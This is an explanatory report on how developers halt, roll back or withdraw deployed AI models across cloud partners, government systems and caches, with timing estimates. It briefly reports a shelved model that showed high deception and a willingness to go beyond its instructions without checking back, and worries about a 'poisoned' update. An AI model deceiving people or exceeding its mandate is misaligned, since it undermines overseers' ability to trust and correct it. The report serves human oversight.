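# Halting or rolling back a deployed AI model across a worldwide serving fleet

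## How a deployed model is served, and what it means to stop it

A deployed AI model is a trained model available to people outside the company that built it. They reach it through a chat app, an API (an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model), or a cloud provider or reseller. Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A popular model runs as many copies at once. Each running copy, loaded on one server or a group of servers, is a replica. All the machines that answer requests with a given model, in every region and at every partner company, make up its serving fleet.

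Developers sometimes need to take a model out of use quickly, for example because a new version behaves badly or a government orders the model shut off. There are several ways to stop a model, some of them controlled by other companies, and they have different effects, so "we stopped the model" can mean several things. Following a single request is the easiest way to see why.

### The path of a request

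Suppose a traveller in Lisbon asks a booking app to change her flight, and the app's maker pays to use one of the Claude models from Anthropic, an American AI developer. The app sends an API her request, the name of a model, and a key that identifies the app's maker as the customer.

The request arrives at a gateway, the server that receives all traffic for the models. Large customers often put their own gateway in front of the developer's. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the one they built at the payments company PayPal. It gives more than 12,000 developers access to over 100 models from several vendors. Before forwarding a request, it authenticates the caller, reads the model's name from the request, looks the name up in a registry, checks whether the caller may use that model, fetches the vendor's credential and applies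 spending limits.

A similar permission check can run on the side that serves the model. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) describes an authorisation service that intercepts every request before it reaches the model, compares the key with a record of the customer's entitlements, and then checks further conditions. It rejects the request as soon as one check fails. This is the obvious place to block a model, since a rejected request never reaches a replica. But the developer does not always run the check. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, on 22 October 2026 the company launched a version of its API that it operates itself but offers through Google Cloud, where Google's access-management system controls access.

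Next the software must work out which model the name refers to. The name can be a snapshot, which is fixed to one version, or an alias, whose underlying version can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the short name of an older model, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, but from the 4.6 generation onwards the short name is itself a snapshot and the weights behind it never change. An earlier page, *The next generation of Claude Models*, said that Anthropic typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

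When something goes wrong, a developer can repoint an alias, and everyone who uses it gets another version without changing their code. Customers who named a snapshot will keep requesting that version, and if it has been removed they get an error until somebody changes the name or the developer redirects it. Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can all change under the same name. A developer can therefore also alter what users see without changing the weights.

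The next step is to choose a region. Developers spread their servers over several parts of the world. They might want to move requests between regions because, according to *SkyWalker* (2025), equipping each region for its own busiest hour is expensive, and sending a request to another region adds at most about 200 milliseconds. Cloud companies already sell this kind of routing. *HACO* (2026), citing public documentation, notes that under the "Global" option on Microsoft's Azure, a request may run in any region where the model is available. The traveller's question could go to Frankfurt or Ohio without her knowing. Switching a model off in one region may therefore only send its traffic to another.

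Inside the region, a router picks a replica, which generates an answer and streams it back piece by piece along the same route. Describing this as the work of one replica is a simplification, because a request may now pass through one pool of machines that processes the prompt and another that generates the reply (Sisodia, 2026, *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane*). The hardware can also vary. Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms when infrastructure bugs degraded some answers in August and September 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). Any replacement version has to work on each platform that will serve it.

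### The control plane and staged rollout

The control plane is the software that tells the fleet which model to run, who may use it and where requests go. Sisodia separates it from the serving engine, the program that runs the model on a machine. An order to stop a model normally goes out through the control plane and takes time to spread. At PayPal, the machines that handle traffic poll for new instructions and load any they find. If loading fails, a machine keeps the last good set.

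That rule is sensible for everyday operation, because a botched update should not take the whole service down. But it can defeat an emergency halt, because a gateway that cannot load the order to block a model will keep admitting requests to it under the old rules. Sasidharan and colleagues' system at least makes this gap visible by reporting separately which revision an administrator has saved and which one the gateways are enforcing.

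New versions usually reach the fleet by staged rollout, in which a few users get the version first and everyone else gets it later. At PayPal, a new model starts out listed but not served, then opens to a named group, then to everybody. OpenAI runs a trial with a small number of users before it launches an update, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During a rollout, old and new replicas run side by side. Rolling back is easiest at this stage because the old version is still loaded and only the traffic has to move. After the last old replica is gone, operators have to load the old version again before they can return traffic to it.

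### Four ways for a model to go, and one that never arrived

A halt stops a model from answering requests, whether or not anything takes its place. Anthropic halted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on a government's order. A rollback replaces a version or a setting with the earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it returned ChatGPT to a previous version of GPT-4o. After a rollback, users may notice only that the model's manner has changed.

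Withdrawal goes further than either, because it ends a released model's availability through every channel. For example, a developer that found a model leaking customers' documents would have to pull it from its own app, its API, the cloud marketplaces and the resellers, not just from the app. Retirement is a planned end of service that the developer announces in advance. Anthropic gives every Claude model name its own retirement schedule. Retirement involves much of the same engineering as withdrawal, but customers have had time to move, so the speed of a retirement is poor evidence of how fast the same company could act in an emergency.

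GPT-6.1 Astra falls just outside these definitions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. A model held back before release does not need to be withdrawn, because no customer's software depends on it and there is no public name to block.

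An unreleased model can also need halting, because developers use their models internally before anyone else does. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. That model ran on a much smaller fleet than a released model would.

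### The steps of a full withdrawal

A full withdrawal has seven steps. The right-hand column of the table gives what has become true once each step is complete.

| Step | What happens | What is then true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Monitoring, users or outsiders reveal a problem | The model is still running |
| 2. Decide | Someone with authority chooses to act, or a government orders it | The model is still running |
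| 3. Block new requests | Gateways refuse the model's name | Nobody can start a new request |
| 4. Drain running ones | Replicas finish the answers they had begun | No replica is producing output |
| 5. Load a replacement | Servers load an earlier version or a different model | Users have a working service without the old model |
| 6. Remove stored copies | The developer and its partners delete the weights | Nobody in the supply chain can simply start it again |
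| 7. Verify | Staff or outsiders test every channel | Someone has checked that the model is gone |

In a rollback, the operator will often load the replacement before draining the old version, so that users always have a model available. PayPal updates its gateway the same way, adding a new copy of the software before removing an old one.

How an operator blocks a model can affect whether requests for it are retried elsewhere. PayPal's gateway gives the same "not found" reply for a model that does not exist and for one that the caller may not use. But when a vendor's server fails to connect or reports that the service is unavailable, the gateway can try once more at another endpoint. If a developer halts a model by shutting down servers without also rejecting requests that name it, customers' software may send those requests to another endpoint.

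Draining a server means letting it finish its current requests while sending it no new ones. This takes seconds for a short text answer, but voice calls can take much longer. Calls through PayPal's gateway can last 30 minutes, so Sasidharan and colleagues allow a server up to an hour to drain before they shut it down. They report more than ten updates during live voice traffic without a dropped call. They were updating their own software and had no reason to hurry, whereas an operator facing a dangerous model could cut the connections at once and accept the broken conversations. Long tasks by AI agents fall somewhere in between, because an agent typically sends a new request for each stage of its work, so blocking new requests will stop it partway through.

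An idle model is easy to mistake for a deleted one. *ModelLess* (2026) presents a serving system in which a model can be "asleep", meaning that it occupies no memory on the GPUs (the processors that run it) but still counts as ready because the system can wake it on demand. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a research cluster that unloads its less popular models when nobody is using them and loads them again at the next request. On either system, an inspector could find no replica running while a complete set of weights remained on disk.

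Some of those disks may belong to others. A partner-held copy is a set of weights in an environment that a cloud provider, government or customer runs, and the developer may have to ask them to delete it. If the developer has published the weights for download, the sixth step is impossible. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed the release of a downloadable model, he said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

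Verification also has to cover cached endpoints, which are stored routes, model lists, sessions or answers that keep a withdrawn model or its output in use after the central switch.

"Stopped" can fairly describe the end of any step from the third to the seventh, and the times may differ enormously. In a hypothetical case, a developer sends out a block at noon, and every gateway has it by 12:02. The last voice call ends at 12:40, and the replacement reaches full capacity at six in the evening. A cloud partner deletes its copy the following Tuesday, and an auditor confirms the deletion a week later. The developer could truthfully say that it stopped the model in two minutes, and a critic that it took nearly two weeks. The figure also depends on when timing starts, since two minutes after the decision might be three days after the first complaint. A claim about speed is therefore of little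 use unless it names the steps at which timing starts and ends.

### What there is to go on

Nobody publishes a full log of a halt or rollback, so the evidence comes from several kinds of source. Platform documents and court filings help establish who holds copies of the model. Calculations and laboratory experiments can show the fastest that machines could load or drop a model, but not how fast anyone has done it. Evidence about real events comes from developers' own postmortems, one worldwide suspension under government order, outages at other global services, tests by outsiders and user complaints. Plans, laws and licence conditions show what companies have promised or could be made to do. Sisodia, who sorts the research on model serving by type of evidence, treats operators' reports as proof that something is feasible in production, but warns that their results are the organisations'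 own and not independent estimates. Postmortems call for the same caution, because whoever writes one chooses which times to include.

Developers say little about their fleets. In its unusually full account of the 2025 bugs, Anthropic wrote that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers probably want to keep these details from competitors, who could use a fleet's size and layout to estimate costs and capacity, and from thieves, who could use a map of where the weights are stored. PayPal could be more open about its gateway, perhaps because it mostly buys access to other companies' models and has fewer weights of its own to protect.

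## What platform documents and court filings say about who holds the copies

A developer can stop any copy of a model on servers that it runs itself. It controls the gateway that admits requests, the control plane that sets which weights each replica loads, and the disks that hold the weights, so it can carry out every step of a withdrawal without asking anyone. When another organisation runs the servers, the developer loses some or all of these controls. Public documents give some idea of which ones, but cloud companies write their public pages mainly to reassure customers about privacy and mention only in passing who could withdraw a model.

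### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models, including Claude, through Amazon Bedrock. According to the AWS help page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each provider's models in a dedicated "model deployment account", a separate area of its cloud that the provider cannot enter. Requests and answers stay on AWS's network, and AWS does not share them with the provider.

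AWS presents this as a privacy promise. If Anthropic cannot enter the account where Claude runs, it cannot read a bank's prompts there, but it also cannot shut Claude down there itself. AWS does not say so, but it seems that a developer who wants a model removed from Bedrock has to ask AWS to do it. AWS is able to, since it revoked access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

AWS does not describe an emergency procedure on the page. It does not explain whom a developer should contact, how quickly AWS would respond, whether it could refuse, or whether it would delete the weights or only stop admitting requests. Its private contracts with developers may settle all of these points. The page is good evidence of what AWS has promised its customers, and AWS would face consequences for breaking that promise.

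The account's isolation also makes it harder for the developer to detect a problem or verify a withdrawal. AWS runs automated abuse detection on Bedrock, but no person sees the inputs and outputs. The developer therefore won't learn from Bedrock traffic that its model has begun to misbehave, and has to rely on complaints or on what it sees on its own servers. After a withdrawal, the developer can open an ordinary customer account and request the model by name. A refusal would show that access is blocked, but not whether the weights are still in the deployment account.

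### Tuned copies and reserved capacity

Customers can adapt a model to their work by training it further on their own examples, which is called tuning or fine-tuning. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* that when a customer does this on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer's use. This too is a promise about privacy, and the document does not explain what happens to the private copy if the developer withdraws the original.

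Whether a tuned model still works after the original is deleted depends partly on how it was tuned. One common method changes weights throughout the model and produces a complete new file that runs without the original. Another leaves the original unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the server combines with the original when it runs the model, so deleting the original disables the adapter. AWS's phrase "private copy" could refer to either a complete file or an adapter.

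An insurer that has tuned a model on ten years of its own claims letters may well regard the result as its property, and AWS might hesitate to delete it at the developer's request. Yet if the developer withdrew the original model because it deceived users, the insurer's version would probably deceive them too. A developer that wants to withdraw a model completely therefore needs a list of the versions tuned from it, and on a partner's cloud only the partner is likely to have one.

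Reserved capacity creates a similar gap. Some customers pay in advance for a fixed amount of a model's output, and the cloud company may set aside replicas for them alone. If an operator halts a model by draining the shared pool of replicas, the reserved ones keep running. Blocking the model's name at the gateway would cut off both, but only if the reserved replicas sit behind the same gateway and use the same name. Otherwise the operator has to find each reservation and stop it separately. It also has to decide what to do about the money customers have prepaid, which might slow the decision to halt more than the engineering does.

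### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for selling access to models, do not necessarily work as Bedrock does, and the company that bills the customer may not be the one that runs the servers. Anthropic launched a version of Claude's API through Google Cloud in October 2026 and runs it itself. Either company should be able to halt a model on that version, Anthropic by unloading the replicas and Google by refusing the requests.

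Anthropic describes the new version as one that it operates, which suggests that Google operates the older Claude service on the same cloud. If so, Anthropic would have to ask Google to remove a model from the older service. The wording of one release note is weak evidence for this, and it doesn't show whether Google, like AWS, blocks developers from accessing the environment where their models run.

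The published description of Azure's "Global" option covers where a request may run but does not establish who holds the weights. A developer might give Microsoft a copy, in which case Microsoft would have to remove the model. Or the developer might keep the weights on its own servers and have Microsoft handle only the login and billing, in which case the developer could stop the model alone. The arrangement could differ between models in the catalogue.

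### Claude on classified networks

The best evidence about copies beyond a developer's reach comes from litigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put models on the US government's classified networks and at its National Laboratories. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov models, which Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through partners' platforms.

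Anthropic's terms forbade using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk". This label lets the government bar a supplier from defence contracts on the ground that it might sabotage or subvert military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, and so had to explain in detail what it could do to a model once the Pentagon had it.

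Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that the company has no "back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government system. According to the brief, Anthropic's staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model, operate the monitoring software around it, or directly see how the Pentagon uses it. Only the contract prohibited the two forbidden uses, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

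A deployed model is static, and Anthropic wrote that it cannot push changes without approval from its customer, the Pentagon. Replacing the model means training a new one, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon then test before anyone may use it. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, a 2026 news report on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, identified the cloud provider as AWS and reported that updates need approval from both AWS and the government. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed model if the Pentagon gives them access, but the company described this as work under the Pentagon's supervision and for the Pentagon's purposes.

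Within the US government, Anthropic's control over Claude depended on which version an agency had bought. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

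### How far to believe the "no kill switch" claim

Anthropic had an obvious motive to play down its power, since it was trying to persuade judges that it could not sabotage the army. Its denial alone would be weak evidence, even under oath. The government's response makes the denial more convincing, because the Pentagon controlled the systems in question, could have had its own engineers look for a back door, and had every reason to reveal one if they found it.

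In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude. His next declaration, a week later, dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

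Judge Rita Lin traced this retreat in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and ruled for the company on most of its claims. In a summary judgment ruling, "undisputed" means that the government offered no evidence to the contrary, not that the judge or an independent engineer had inspected a server.

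In the Washington case, the government did not entirely drop the idea. According to Anthropic's brief, Michael submitted a further declaration there that listed ways the company could affect its models after delivery and mentioned the engineers with clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers work only where the Pentagon admits them. That seems right, but it means "no login" is true only in the sense that Anthropic cannot log in without the customer's permission.

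Anthropic's claim is also narrower than headlines suggest, because it concerns models inside secure government systems under the arrangements in force in early 2026. It does not apply to the Claude app or to the API that Anthropic runs, where the company can cut customers off. In the same statement, Amodei writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Claude access for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

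### The government's case against a supplier's veto

The government still had two arguments that Anthropic could disrupt operations without a remote switch. One was about the contract. Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception for a forbidden use. On this view, the contract alone lets a supplier delay an operation, because officers must either wait for its permission or break the agreement. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted such a role and had proposed contract language disavowing it.

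The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" next version with hidden flaws, since a company that cannot reach a running model still decides how to train its replacement. Anthropic agreed that it could influence its models before delivery, but pointed to the government's testing. Judge Lin wrote in the District Court order that many software suppliers could try to slip something into an update, and she saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic except that it had argued with its customer in public.

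The appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, reached a different outcome from hers. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found sufficient support for the Pentagon's worry that Claude might fail the military, given the model's built-in limits and an unresolved dispute over terms. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without having bad motives. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as looking at what the company does and "not *why*" it does it. The majority defined "deny" as declining to grant or allow.

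Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at covert subversion and that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not engaged in it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so. The ruling may therefore change, but that is unlikely to alter the technical picture, because the majority's reasons, as reported, do not depend on a remote switch.

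The majority's reading does change suppliers' incentives. If openly enforcing a restriction can make a company a supply chain risk, a remote off-switch would presumably look worse, so a developer that wants military customers has a good reason never to build one.

### Withdrawal as a safeguard and as a threat

Oddly, Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI, went to court to show that it could not turn its own model off. But both Anthropic and the government wanted some parties to be able to withdraw the model and others not to. A supplier's off-switch could deprive a commander of a tool in the middle of an operation, and an attacker who stole control of the switch could use it too. Yet when the government decided that Claude was a risk, it responded by withdrawing Claude. Anthropic reassured the Pentagon that it had no such switch, while its commercial service relies on being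 able to intervene.

Federal agencies cut off their own access to Anthropic's models after President Trump ordered them on the afternoon of 27 February to stop using the company's technology. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, announced that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models there, and the government's personnel office announced that it had blocked access to Claude. In early March the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission gave instructions to remove Claude from a website. By the end of the first week of March, the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models in its systems. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove them because replacing Claude there was a larger job.

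These statements are the agencies' announcements and instructions, collected in the District Court order. The word "immediately" in a press release is not a measured time, and the statements describe different kinds of stop. A firewall rule, for example, blocks an agency's staff from using a model while every replica keeps running for other customers. Still, the agencies could act without Anthropic's help, while Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon's copies on its own.

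If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a Claude Gov model that the Pentagon had not noticed, it would have to tell the Pentagon or the contractor that runs the platform, and persuade them to act. They could block the model, or go back to an earlier approved version if they had kept one. A repaired version would first need training and then testing. Anthropic would have less evidence to show them than it would for an ordinary customer, because it cannot see the prompts or the monitor's scores. The Pentagon's independence protects it from a capricious supplier, but it also means Anthropic could not act on its own if the Pentagon did not believe the warning.

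### Customer-run and disconnected installations

Any customer that runs a model's weights on its own machines is in roughly the Pentagon's position, and a site with no internet connection is even harder for the developer to reach. The developer can stop selling updates and support, but the existing copy keeps working. An old model may keep running on such a site for years after it has been withdrawn everywhere else.

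A developer could build in some control before delivery, for example with a lease. The software must then contact the developer periodically, and it stops if it cannot renew the lease. The length of the lease sets the longest time that a withdrawn model can keep running, so under a 30-day lease, a model withdrawn on the 1st could answer questions until the end of the month. A one-hour lease would shorten that time, but a cut cable could then shut down a hospital's working model within an hour. A permanently disconnected site cannot renew, so it would need a fixed expiry date, which the customer could defeat by altering the software or perhaps the clock.

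Another method is to deliver the weights encrypted and release the key each time a server loads them. If the supplier withholds the key, new replicas can't start, but those already running have the decrypted weights in memory and continue until somebody restarts them. Either method would give the supplier the kind of power the Pentagon objected to, so customers with the most sensitive uses are likely to refuse it.

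### Openly downloadable weights

A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once its weights are published. The developer can take down its download page, hosting sites can remove their copies, and cloud companies can stop serving the model. None of this deletes the copies people have already downloaded, and nobody has a complete list of who has them. These measures can still reduce use, since most people want a model that someone else runs for them and will switch to another when it is no longer offered.

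Finding copies is difficult even on cooperative hosts. A host can calculate a file's hash, a short fingerprint, and search for other files with the same hash, but this finds only exact copies. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and users routinely tune models or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. The developer of a downloadable model can therefore end its own service and ask others to end theirs, but it cannot honestly announce that the model is gone.

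### Cached endpoints

Some copies remain after a model is stopped, even where the developer and its partners control all the servers. Computers routinely keep copies of data that is slow to fetch, and an order to stop the model does not automatically reach those copies.

Before an app contacts a server, it looks up the server's address by name and stores the answer for a set period to save time. If an operator halts a model by pointing the name to a different address, apps that have stored the old address will keep using the old servers until it expires. A connection that is already open may last longer. The operator can prevent both problems by making the old servers refuse requests for the model too.

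**Client model lists.** Many apps store a downloaded menu of available models. After a model is withdrawn, its name can stay on the menu until the app refreshes the list, and a company's own gateway may list it until an administrator edits the registry. A user who picks the old name usually gets an error, but the request succeeds if the app has stored a direct route to another provider that still serves the model. The menu is therefore not proof of whether a model is still running.

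Serving systems often send every message in a conversation to the same replica, because a different one would have to reprocess the earlier messages. If the gateway checks permission only when the session opens, a conversation that began before the model was blocked can continue afterward. Checking permission for each message prevents this for text, but not for a voice call over a single connection.

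A gateway can save an answer and return it the next time someone asks the same question, without contacting the model. If a developer withdraws a model because it gives wrong drug doses, a pharmacy app whose gateway has saved one of those doses could keep giving it out after every replica has stopped. The developer would have no way to notice, because it would see no traffic. The gateway's owner can delete the stored answers or wait for them to expire, but can delete only the withdrawn model's answers if the gateway recorded which model wrote each one.

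Operators keep weights on the disks of serving machines so that a replica can restart without downloading a very large file. After a halt, automatic recovery software may detect that a replica is missing and restart it from these files. To prevent this, the operator first has to change the control plane's instructions so that no machine tries to load the model, then delete the files, including any backups. If the files are encrypted, destroying every copy of the key has the same effect as deleting them.

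Leftover weights matter most because only they let somebody run the model again. A stale address or menu does no harm once every server rejects requests for the model by name, and a stored answer can only repeat what the model already wrote. Stored answers are also awkward because customers often hold them and may not know it.

### Who can stop which copy

For copies outside the developer's own servers, the evidence of deletion is mostly the custodian's own statement. Outsiders can test whether a public endpoint refuses requests, and an auditor with access could examine logs and disks. Platform pages and sworn statements help establish who would have to act, but they contain no timings of a developer-requested withdrawal, so they cannot show how long the custodian would take.

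| Copy | Custodian | Means of stopping it | Proof available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Block the name, unload replicas, delete the weights | Outside requests; the developer's logs, if it shares them |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Ask AWS to block and remove the model | Outside requests show the block; deletion rests on AWS's word |
| Customer's tuned copy on Bedrock | AWS, for the customer | Ask AWS, which may need to deal with the customer | The customer can test it; outsiders generally cannot |
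| Reserved capacity | Whoever runs the reserved replicas | Include each reservation in the order to stop | The customer can test it; the operator's logs |
| Google Cloud, version operated by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic unloads the replicas, or Google refuses access | Outside requests; Anthropic's logs |
| Google Cloud, older Claude service | Probably Google | Probably a request to Google | Outside requests show a block only |
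| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft or the developer, depending on the arrangement | The party that runs the servers stops it; Microsoft may also be able to refuse access | Outside requests show a block only |
| Customer-run or disconnected installation | Customer | Ask the customer, or let a built-in lease expire | The customer's statement, or an inspection on site |
| Pentagon's classified systems | The Pentagon, its contractors and cloud provider | Ask the Pentagon, which can block or remove it | Government statements; no public test |
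| Openly downloadable weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Remove hosted copies and ask others to stop | None that could cover every copy |

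## Calculation and experiment: how fast a fleet could stop or change models

When a developer runs the servers itself, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how long it would take to halt a model or roll it back. The two need separate formulas. A halt only requires the order to reach every server and running requests to finish, so the model's size makes almost no difference. A rollback also requires every server to get a different set of weights, and the operator usually can't take all the servers out of service at once.

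### The time to halt

*Halt time = time for the block to spread + longest request allowed to finish*

Halting a model can take as long as the block takes to reach every gateway plus the length of the longest request, because the last gateway may admit a long request just before the block arrives. If the block takes two minutes to spread and the longest request is a 30-minute voice call, a call could still be running 32 minutes after the order. An operator who cuts off running requests can finish in about two minutes. Neither time depends on the number of servers, so a fleet of 10,000 can halt about as fast as a fleet of ten, provided the block reaches the gateways equally quickly.

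The formula fails if a gateway never loads the order, which can happen under PayPal's rule of keeping the last good set of instructions. The operator then needs a second way to stop the model, such as unloading the replicas.

### The time to roll back

Operators usually roll back in batches, so that the rest of the fleet can go on serving users. The servers in a batch drain, load the earlier weights and warm up. Warming up covers whatever a server does between having the weights and being ready for users, such as setting aside memory and running trial requests. If each batch waits for the one before it:

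*Rollback time = number of batches × (drain + load + warm-up)*

The number of batches is 1 divided by the share of servers taken out at once, rounded up. An operator who takes out 30% at a time needs four batches, since three would cover only 90% of the fleet.

In an invented example, a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 GB), and each server reads them at 10 GB a second, which takes 100 seconds. Draining takes 300 seconds and warming up another 300, so each batch of servers takes 700 seconds. An operator who takes out 5% of the servers at a time needs 20 batches, or about 3.9 hours. At 25%, the rollback takes four batches, or about 47 minutes.

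Loading accounts for only a seventh of the 3.9 hours, so even hardware that made it instantaneous would shorten the rollback only to 3.3 hours. Taking out twice as many servers at a time would halve it, but the operator can only take out servers that it can spare. If users keep 80% of a region's servers busy at the 8 p.m. peak, taking out 25% would leave some users waiting. At 4 a.m., half the servers might be free, so the same rollback could be much faster.

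If the router spreads requests evenly over the running servers, about half of all requests during those 3.9 hours still go to the bad version. A developer that cannot accept this can block the bad version first and then reload the whole fleet at once. In the example, this takes 700 seconds, during which nobody has service.

These estimates hold only if every server can read at full speed, however many are reading. But the servers may all fetch the weights from one shared store. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 servers and the store can deliver a combined 1 TB a second. If all the servers read their 1 TB of weights at once, loading takes about 1,000 seconds instead of 100. The store can supply only 100 servers at full speed, so batches larger than that save less time than the simple formula gives.

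| Servers taken out at once | Batches | Total time if every server reads at 10 GB/s | Total time if all share a 1 TB/s store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50 servers) | 20 | 3.9 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 25% (250 servers) | 4 | 47 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 100% (1,000 servers) | 1 | 12 minutes, with no service | 27 minutes, with no service |

### Experiments on loading weights

Engineers have measured loading times closely, though mostly for purposes other than rollback. Cloud companies want to add replicas quickly when demand jumps. Developers who train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, have to send new weights after each training step to the machines that generate the model's attempts. Both jobs require loading weights onto many machines quickly, as a rollback does.

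Early work focused on loading weights from storage. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a system that did this 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than the common tools of the time. But disks are slow compared with the network that links GPUs. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with 8 billion weights takes 12.8 seconds to reach a GPU from a solid-state disk. The system it describes avoids the limit of the shared store by copying weights from GPUs that already hold them. Each receiving machine passes the weights on to the next, so sending them to many machines takes little longer than sending them to one. The system readied six replicas of a 24-billion-weight model in 1.2 seconds. Because a model runs layer by layer, the new replicas began helping with requests before they had all their weights, by computing the layers they had. *λScale* (2025) describes a similar way of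 serving during loading.

After a complete rollout, no running replica has the earlier version, so to roll back, at least one machine has to get it from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues keep a copy of every model in the main memory of some machine in the cluster, which would be enough to start the chain of copying. The machines must also copy from the right source, or they will spread the version they were meant to replace. In *ModelLess*, a new replica copies only from one with the same weight version, and a replica can become a source only after it has successfully generated an answer with those weights.

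Other systems replace the weights inside serving software that is already running. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the trillion-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a tool for this called *Checkpoint Engine*. According to the tool's PyPI page, updating Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds. In the published benchmark, updating 16 replicas took only about 40% longer than updating one. The tool sends out weights held in the servers' main memory, so a developer could roll back at this speed only if the earlier version were already there. In *TENT*, Ren, Qin and colleagues (2026) made the same tool about 20% faster on one large model by sending data over whichever network links were least busy.

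The fastest result is in *fabric-lib* (2025), which describes moving Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems gathered the weights on one machine before sending them out, but in this one every training GPU sends its share directly to the GPUs that need it, on a schedule worked out in advance. The training GPUs spent 0.5 seconds reassembling weights that training had split up and almost 0.4 seconds waiting for one another. Almost all the sending overlapped with other work. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) similarly reports that a 260 GB transfer needs about 0.7 seconds of network time per receiving machine, and that most of the time goes to gathering, converting and loading the weights.

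*DeepServe* (2025) lists five steps for starting a replica from nothing: preparing the machine, starting the serving software, loading the weights, warming up, and announcing the replica to the rest of the system. Its designers keep some replicas waiting with the software already started. They also cut most of the warm-up by measuring in advance how much memory a model needs, and send a dummy message so that the first user does not get a slow reply. A well-prepared fleet may therefore need less than the 300 seconds of warm-up in the invented example. Replacing weights in running software skips the first two steps, but it is simplest when both versions have the same design.

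Distance matters far more than any of this. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending a 247 GB model between two AWS regions through cloud storage takes 750 seconds. A trillion-weight model takes 87.5 minutes, not counting the time to save and load it. A developer that kept the earlier weights in only one region might wait more than an hour before another region could begin to load them. Storing a copy in every region prevents this delay, but leaves more copies to protect from theft and to delete in a full withdrawal.

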